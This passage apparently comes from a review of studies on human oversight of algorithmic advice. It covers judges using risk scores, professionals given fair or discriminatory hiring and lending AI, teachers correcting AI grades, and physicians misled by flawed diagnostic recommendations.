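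Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined real sentencing decisions in Virginia. In 2002, the state began scoring people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, and recommending alternatives to prison or jail for those with the lowest scores. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. They could easily ignore one, because a sentence within the usual range still complied with the state's guidelines and required no written justification.

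The score nevertheless had some influence. Defendants just below the cutoff for a recommendation should be almost identical to those just above it, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Most convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, so some of this influence must have worked through prosecutors.

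In a Wisconsin county, researchers could measure the effect of advice more directly because they randomised whether the judge saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from this experiment, an interim set that Imai and colleagues had studied earlier. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, made a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

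| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge decided otherwise, without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Release without payment | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreements by about 19%, with a margin of error of about 6% to 32%. This is the nearest equivalent to a switch rate, and it is far below the rates in the drone experiments, though it is a net figure and would not show any decisions that moved away from the advice. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

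### Did the departures improve decisions?

It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without payment. Ben-Michael and colleagues addressed this by using the random assignment, which should give the two groups of cases the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge correctly releases more of these people in one group, the judge must impose needless bail on fewer of them, by the same amount. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

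The recommendations made the judge agree with the algorithm more often but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. There was also no clear sign that they helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject. Following the algorithm every time would probably have been worse, because the algorithm would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail in a US city, found that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have. Most chose their overrides no better than at random (an override gap of about zero). The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence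 against an adult. The worse judges more often jailed people for having an address in another state, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

The two studies are compatible because they involved different algorithms in different places. The judge in Wisconsin resisted an overly harsh algorithm, while most of the judges in the city rejected predictions that were better than their own.

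Whether Virginia judges made better decisions when they departed from the algorithm's recommendations depends on the purpose of sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. If judges had fully followed the algorithm, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by four. In the 2024 version of the study, they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

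A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge who resists the recommendation for that reason is making a moral judgment, not a prediction error. Some departures were less defensible. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

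### Are professionals harder to sway?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The finding of modest effects is well supported. Stevenson and Doleac even found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time rather than growing complacent. Over-reliance is harder to rule out, because researchers cannot plant errors in real cases and count how many the judge catches.

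Judges do not seem to switch as often as participants in the drone task did, but professional training is only one possible reason. Judges hear arguments and see evidence that the algorithm does not use, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of an image. Laypeople in Agudo and colleagues' experiments also had evidence in front of them, and they seldom deferred outright either. RisCanvi's users are professionals, yet they almost never disagree with it. They have to confirm or change its estimate, and the system makes changing it harder, while Virginia judges could ignore a recommendation without penalty. How an institution treats disagreement may matter as much as who is making the decision.

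Judges also have careers to protect. If a defendant reoffends after release, a judge who followed a recommendation can place some of the blame on it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues report that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

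## Hiring and lending with a biased or a fair adviser

Recruiters and loan officers answer to employers who want productive workers and repaid loans. An adviser can serve the employer well and still wrong the applicants, for example by scoring women lower because they are women. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals would correct such an adviser. They did the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with the human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act in mind.

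The researchers wanted the professionals to judge real people, so they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. For the hiring scenario, the applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four single-digit numbers, and managed 61 sums on average. For the lending scenario, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, which an investment would turn into 300, and said how much they would pay back, if anything. They offered 108 points on average.

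Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same two countries chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid. Applicants received money only if someone picked them.

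About a third of the professionals chose without help, a third had advice from a "fair" AI and a third from a discriminatory one. The researchers trained both systems on the applicants' results. The discriminatory AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the fair AI left both out. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each trait, so users of the discriminatory AI might see a plus for one applicant being male and a minus for the other being female. The researchers had also warned these users that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Few employers get such a clear warning about a real system, so the bias should have been easy to catch.

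The fair AI was fair only in a limited sense, because a system that has no data on gender can still disadvantage women if it favours applicants with high incomes and women earn less.

### Equally followed and mostly ignored

When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant about 55% of the time. They did so whether the AI was fair or discriminatory, although the researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair one more often.

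A rate of 55% sounds like moderate reliance. But the Commission unit that ran the project reported in EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A later article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasised instead that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. These descriptions are compatible, because there were only two applicants to choose from. Someone who never looked at the grades would still pick the recommended applicant about half the time. If a tenth of choices simply followed the AI and the rest ignored it, the recommended applicant would win 55% of the time:

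0.10 + (0.90 × 0.50) = 0.55

This is a rough estimate, because the applicants the AI preferred may also have looked better to people who ignored it. The AI's grades still had some effect after the researchers controlled for the applicants' traits. But nobody chose before seeing the advice, so the study could not measure a switch rate.

The applicants' performance also suggests that the professionals made little use of the advice.

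| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid if bankers had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done by the people hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done if recruiters had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals did about as well as they would have by picking applicants at random, with or without an AI. Always following the AI would have earned them more, and always following the discriminatory one would have earned them the most. The table probably overstates how well both systems perform, since the researchers trained them on the same applicants the systems later graded. Even so, the professionals had a financial reason to accept morally worse advice. This is realistic, because an employer can profit from discrimination if a protected trait predicts performance.

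Suppose we count every recommendation from the discriminatory AI as bad and every recommendation from the fair AI as sound. For the largest differences in grade, professionals then overrode about 45% of each kind. The catch rate equals the false override rate, so the override gap is about zero. The professionals rejected much of the discriminatory advice, but no more than they would have rejected from any adviser they mostly ignored.

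This calculation is crude, because many of the discriminatory AI's recommendations were harmless. If the applicant it preferred was also better educated and had a better interview score, a fair AI might have preferred the same person. If gender or nationality decided only a fifth of its recommendations, and people overrode those 65% of the time and the rest 45% of the time, the gap between the two kinds would be a substantial 20 points. But people would override the discriminatory AI 49% of the time overall, only four points more than the fair one. The experiment could have missed a difference that small.

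The adviser graded applicants on individual traits, including nationality and gender. A better grade for being German made people more likely to choose the German applicant, even after the researchers controlled for nationality itself, so people did not filter out that part of the advice. Grades for gender had only a marginal effect, so people may have partly discounted them.

The professionals also rated the discriminatory AI about as fair and accurate as the other one, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it detectably more often than those who said they had not.

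### What the advice did to the bias

Without an AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, although the bankers showed no gender preference. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, presumably because that AI gave no grade for gender and so drew attention to other traits. With the discriminatory AI, male professionals favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues describe a general bias against women in their summary, but their detailed results show it among the male professionals and a weaker shift among the female ones.

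The fair AI did not correct nationality bias. German professionals favoured Germans both when they chose alone and when they used the fair AI. Italian professionals showed no bias against Italians when they chose alone, but those who used the discriminatory AI did.

Advice that people mostly ignored could still change these biases because the biases were small to begin with. Following the advice in a tenth of cases changes about one choice in 20, which is enough to cancel or reverse a slight preference. A company that makes thousands of such choices could therefore discriminate because of an AI whose advice its staff rarely follow.

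Gaudeul and colleagues also tested an argument by the economist Khan that even an unbiased AI could make discrimination worse. Suppose a recruiter hires a man unless the woman is better by at least two points, and the woman's true quality is seven while the man's is six. If an AI reports this accurately, the recruiter hires the man. Without the AI, the recruiter has to guess, and might rate the woman eight and the man five, and so hire her. Accurate information removes the lucky mistakes that sometimes protect people from prejudice. The argument is sound, but these professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without an AI. They may have used the AI too little for it to make their judgements more accurate.

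### The reasons professionals gave

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, and seven of them joined group workshops. Most liked using AI to process data but were warier of it as an adviser, especially for important decisions. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, and doubted that it could assess an interview. Several said that a person considers how an applicant's traits fit together, whereas the AI adds them up one by one. The AI did in fact combine traits, and the researchers blame the misunderstanding on their own display, which showed a separate grade for each trait.

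When fairness conflicted with company policy, they tended to side with the company. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether its recommendations had turned out well.

Loyalty to the employer may explain why participants did not object more to the discriminatory AI, but not why they followed it so little, since following it would have brought in more money. The lack of feedback explains that better, because people who never learn how the AI's choices perform have little reason to prefer them to their own. But the interviews relied on a few volunteers looking back on their decisions, and in the main experiment people's accounts did not reliably match what they had done.

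In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals clearly did not show automation bias, but it is less clear whether they were averse to algorithms, because no one received the same grades from a human adviser.

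### Following advice that fits a stereotype

The conference paper also concludes that people followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This resembles selective adherence, which Liu and Moore's participants may have shown when they acted more readily on verdicts that suited their politics. But a recruiter who prefers Germans and never looks at the grades will also agree with a pro-German AI more often than one who prefers Italians.

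Selective adherence means that advice has more effect on people who already lean the same way. The Joint Research Centre's evidence for it is mixed. The discriminatory AI moved men towards male applicants more than it moved women, as selective adherence would predict. But when the researchers compared people by the preferences they had stated beforehand, the AI mostly shifted everyone by a similar amount. The professionals' prejudices and the AI's bias seem largely to have added together, without either making the other much stronger.

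Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested selective adherence more directly in three experiments. In the first, members of the public judged a teacher's performance. Either an algorithm or a human expert gave them a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers take this as evidence against automation bias, but people could have trusted both advisers too much.

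The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This bias was about equally strong whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert. An algorithm could still make the bias worse in practice, because a decision that follows a computer's prediction looks neutral even if people follow only the predictions that confirm a stereotype.

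The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and selective adherence did not appear. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, a well-publicised failure may protect people better than a rule requiring human review of each decision, though the protection might fade as people forget the failure.

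Other explanations are possible. Civil servants may have more practice than the public at treating cases alike, or they may have guessed what the study was about and taken care not to look prejudiced. The effect in the second experiment may also have been due to chance. To test whether the scandal explains the result, the researchers would need to compare officials who had been reminded of it with others who had not, or repeat the experiment in a country that had no such scandal. Selective adherence is a plausible danger, but there is evidence of it in only some studies.

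### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Teachers' grades also affect students' opportunities. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work in their own subject. The teachers received a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from a colleague or an AI grading system. They then gave their own grade.

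For half the teachers, the grade of 5 was too harsh, because four of the five answers were right and the fair grade was 8. For the other half, it was too lenient, because only one answer was right and the fair grade was 2.

The main outcome is what the researchers call the "grading fairness gap". It is the number of points between the teacher's grade and the fair grade, in either direction:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

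The "fairness" measure records how inaccurately a teacher judged one piece of work. It does not compare groups, such as boys and girls or rich and poor students. The experiment also cannot provide an override gap, because every suggested grade was wrong.

| Error in the suggested grade | Average gap, grade from a colleague | Average gap, grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
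| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points larger, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 0.5. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from this adjusted estimate, while the unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

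Teachers who kept the 5 would have had a gap of three points. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair grade, the averages for harsh grades would mean that 54% caught a colleague's error and 47% caught the AI's. These percentages are only illustrations, because many teachers probably chose something in between. Still, the label's effect was modest compared with the number of errors that teachers left partly or wholly uncorrected, whoever had made them, even with a list of right and wrong answers in front of them.

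The table also shows that teachers left larger errors in place when the suggested grade was too generous than when it was too harsh, whichever label it carried. This qualifies the idea that teachers are drawn to harshness, and it resembles the reluctance to harm that people showed in the drone experiments. Believing that an AI had given the grade seems to have made teachers slightly less resistant to harshness.

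Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so the ratings may be rationalisations, as in the drone experiments. The paper also reports that teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Another possible explanation is that teachers suspect a harsh colleague, but not a machine, of being in a bad mood or disliking the student.

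The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Familiarity with computers did not seem to make people better at catching a computer's mistakes. The teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they considered it slightly unethical to let AI grade students. Many who commented worried that it would overlook illness or a difficult home life.

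### Getting people to check

If people overlook errors in plain view, an obvious remedy is to make them look harder. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, nearly all students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

The dashboard made three mistakes for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the mistakes only by clicking through from the opening page to an applicant's details. The researchers recorded how many pages participants visited, how often they clicked and how long they stayed.

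One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made participants responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

The warning about errors led to more checking on some measures. For the first job, people who had read it opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the basic group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. The reminder of responsibility made no significant difference to checking, although people who read it said they felt more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that taking part in an experiment already makes people feel that someone is evaluating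 them, so the reminder may have added little.

Neither message significantly improved the choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The groups, with about 30 people each, were also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. People who looked at more of the applicants' details tended to choose better, but they may have been more careful or capable to begin with. If so, making others click more would not produce the same results.

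People who had read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7 in the basic group. The rating partly reflects their extra effort, because some of the questions were about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard's assessments. Still, an organisation that relied on its reviewers' own opinions would conclude that the warning had worked, even if the reviewers caught no more errors.

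Changing the display did not help either. Some participants saw a single suitability score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single score spent less time on the opening page, but they checked the details about as much and chose about as well. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend showing information in a less condensed form, though their results do little to support this.

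Checking an applicant's file is also better at revealing a missing qualification than at revealing discrimination. Any one choice of a man over a similar woman could have an innocent explanation, so discrimination may be visible only across many decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations monitor the combined decisions of people and AI for bias, and let users record why they overrode a recommendation. Kupfer and colleagues propose planting errors in a system and pointing them out to users who miss them. The planted errors would also help an employer measure its reviewers' override gap.

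## Doctors given wrong recommendations

Experimenters have also deliberately put errors in the advice that doctors receive. Unlike disagreements about promises or trolley problems, a doctor's disagreement with an AI about whether a patient has a heart murmur is about a question of fact. The stakes are moral because the patient bears the consequences of a mistake. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may send a sick patient home or treat a healthy one, and the patient may not even know that the doctor consulted an AI.

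### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. According to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

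Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their leading diagnosis and sensible next steps, according to *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), an earlier registration of the trial.

| | All six recommendations sound | Three of six flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
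| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 8 to 20.

The averages understate the harm that one flawed recommendation did, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones:

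(84.9 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 73.3

That is a drop of 23 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Flawed advice could hardly have affected those who never read it, so the drop among those who did may have been about 33 points per flawed case.

The physicians could see the advice before they gave any diagnosis, so the trial cannot measure how often the advice changed their diagnoses. A low score also does not prove that a physician adopted ChatGPT's mistake, because one who spotted the error but lost time over it could have dropped points too. All the physicians had taken the AI course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable but not whether the training helped.

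### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. In a critique of the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. A misleading note from a senior colleague or a mistake in a textbook might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT.

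To settle this, a further group could read the same flawed recommendations, word for word, believing that a human specialist had written them. If this group scored as badly as the ChatGPT group, the problem would be that physicians accept advice too readily in general. If it scored better, some of the ChatGPT group's errors would come from knowing that the advice was a machine's.

The trial also lacked a group that received no advice, so the difference between the flawed-advice and sound-advice groups combines the harm of flawed advice with the lost benefit of sound advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, then those given a mixture of sound and flawed advice did no worse, on average, than they would have without ChatGPT.

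In an older experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, and two of the diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from an AI, and the other half thought it came from an experienced radiologist.

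Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and labeling it as AI advice made no significant difference. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, yet their diagnoses suggest that they relied on it just as much. Landes and colleagues found the same mismatch with moral advice, between how much people trusted it and how much it influenced them.

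This supports the objection, though a modest effect of the label, like the one on the Greek teachers' grading, could have gone undetected. Qazi and colleagues would probably have found most of the same effect if the adviser had been human.

Physicians might accept wrong advice from a colleague just as readily, but that would change the explanation for their errors more than the danger to patients. Hospitals keep a physician in charge of an AI partly to catch its mistakes, and this safeguard fails when the physician misses one, even if they would also have missed a colleague's. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's misconception affects the patients that colleague advises on. The explanation still matters for choosing a remedy. If physicians are too ready to accept advice from anyone, a course on the weaknesses of language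 models addresses only part of the problem.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the next trial by the group at Lahore University of Management Sciences, which tests a different kind of remedy, a behavioural nudge. A nudge is a small change in how people receive information or make a choice that doesn't restrict their options. This nudge is for physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 and combines information that anchors them to the model's baseline accuracy with a second element specific to each case.

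Judging such a nudge requires knowing whether physicians reject more of the sound advice as well as more of the flawed advice. The case-specific part therefore seems more promising, provided it identifies the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. An average accuracy figure cannot identify those cases, and it becomes misleading if the system becomes less accurate.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

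A diagnostic system may work well for months and then fail because of a technical fault, a cyberattack or a change in the patient population. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

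Participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

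Participants answered correctly 81% of the time in the first block of ten and 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI always gave the wrong one in the last block, so every correct answer was an override. Participants therefore overrode 58% of its recommendations in that block and accepted the other 42%.

The first block gives a rough idea of the false override rate. Nine in ten recommendations were sound, so an accuracy of 81% means that participants overrode between 10% and 21% of the sound ones. Subtracting this rate from the catch rate in the last block gives an override gap of about 40 points, compared with 27 points in Berger and colleagues' data. A doctor who was right 80% of the time would be a better safeguard if they ignored the AI entirely, because they would catch 80% of its errors and override 20% of its sound advice, a gap of 60 points.

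Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. They often classified a recording correctly at first and then switched to a wrong answer. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the 40 recordings, even in the last block, where they saw the same mismatched pictures, so neither tiredness nor the pictures can easily explain why their final answers got worse.

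After the experiment, six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

The doctors had better evidence that their adviser was faulty than the participants in the drone task did. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI really is 96% accurate, with mistakes independent of the doctor's, the two will disagree about roughly two recordings in ten. An AI that is always wrong will disagree whenever the doctor is right, or about eight times in ten. A 96% accurate AI would produce that many disagreements in only about two blocks out of 10,000.

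Repeated disagreements like this show that either the AI or the doctor is doing badly, but not which. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that many participants blamed themselves. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI did, even though the accuracy of those answers did not fall. The AI's advertised accuracy may have encouraged this. By the formula for weighing two people's accuracy, an AI that is right 96% of the time will be right in about 86% of its disagreements with a doctor who is right 80% of the time. A doctor who believed the advertised figure therefore had good reason to give way at first, but was mistaken to keep believing it after the evidence contradicted it.

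### Judging first

Schlicker and colleagues predicted that people who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation would be better at catching its errors. But in the last block, 52% of their answers were correct, compared with 65% in the group that saw the recommendation first. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the difference could be due to chance and is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The result still makes a large benefit unlikely in this task. Judging first also gave little detectable protection to participants in Agudo and colleagues' guilt task.

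The group that judged first also noticed the decline no more often than the other group (33% compared with 42%, when asked directly). This is surprising, because they had their own clear answer to compare with each recommendation, while someone who sees the recommendation before listening may never find out that they would have disagreed. Perhaps the group that judged first took each disagreement as a sign that they had made a mistake.

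*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study with contrasting results. In the study, led by Xu, nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but they too deferred more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

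The two studies' results may differ because of participants' ability at the task, or their confidence in that ability. Participants in the heart-sound study rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, and only 17% had used digital recordings before. Making a first judgement may protect people against wrong advice only if they have some confidence in that judgement. Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and students made up over a third of the heart-sound sample. However, experience made no detectable difference in that sample, which included only 11 experienced physicians.

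### Patients who contradict the AI

Practising doctors can learn from whether their patients get better, but both the Lahore trial and the heart-sound study left out this feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would use it to overrule an AI. They ran two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they were doctors.

Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

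At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and zero in the second.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
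| 1, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the high-sensitivity label and thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment, a typical participant withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 fictional patients labelled low-sensitivity, including six or seven who would have recovered only if they had received it.

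The doctors' own choices also made the labels look right. In the first experiment, doctors gave the drug to more of the high-sensitivity patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of the others. To see that the labels were wrong, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, about 70% of whom recovered in both groups (19 of 27 high-sensitivity patients and 12 of 17 others).

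Even a doctor who made that comparison could have kept some belief in the labels, because with so few patients, equal recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of more than 20 percentage points. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable for a disease nobody had heard of, but argue that the doctors' ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they saw.

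The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. If 70% of patients recover untreated, no drug can raise the rate by more than 30 points, so ratings of 68 and 47 cannot be correct answers to the question the researchers had in mind. Some participants may instead have reported how often patients recovered on the drug, without subtracting how often they recovered anyway. In both experiments, the rating for high-sensitivity patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. This would be a common mistake about evidence, and the AI would not be to blame for it. But it does not explain why participants rated the drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label, who recovered just as often.

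It is also unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in two earlier experiments with members of the public, in which they did not present the classification as AI-based. In the first of the new experiments, doctors who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow its labels detectably more. Zwaan and colleagues' objection to the Lahore trial therefore applies here too. The label may have influenced the doctors because it was the first thing they learned about a patient, regardless of its source.

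### What the doctors could have checked

The doctors had more to go on than the drone participants, who relied on memory.

| Study | What they could check the advice against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | The written case and conventional diagnostic resources | Scores about 12 points lower with half the advice flawed |
| Gaube and colleagues | The X-ray and a short case history | 28% of radiologists and 42% of other physicians wrong in both flawed cases |
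| Schlicker and colleagues | A recording they could replay as often as they liked, and its picture | 42% of wrong recommendations accepted in the last block |
| Vinas and colleagues | The recoveries of 60 patients | Labels still influenced treatment and ratings at the end |

Having the evidence available was not enough, partly because people need skill to use it. A doctor who cannot reliably hear a murmur gains little from replaying the recording, and rewards for accuracy would not provide that skill.

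Wrong recommendations also mislead experienced doctors, though less often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists viewed 50 complete mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked. They received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

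Explanations do not necessarily make up for a lack of skill either. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from its wrong advice.

In the military experiments, people seemed to resist a machine when they thought they could see the answer for themselves. The doctors listening to heart sounds had good evidence and used it well without advice, but lost confidence in it when a supposedly excellent system kept disagreeing with them.

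The studies also called for two kinds of checking. A doctor can check a single recommendation by going back to the patient's X-ray or looking up a symptom, but can detect a decline in a system's reliability, or a label that predicts nothing, only by tallying many cases. Participants in the heart-sound study were partly successful at checking single recommendations, since they still overrode more than half of the wrong ones in the last block. Most of them failed at checking across many cases, and the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments did badly at it even though they learned every outcome.

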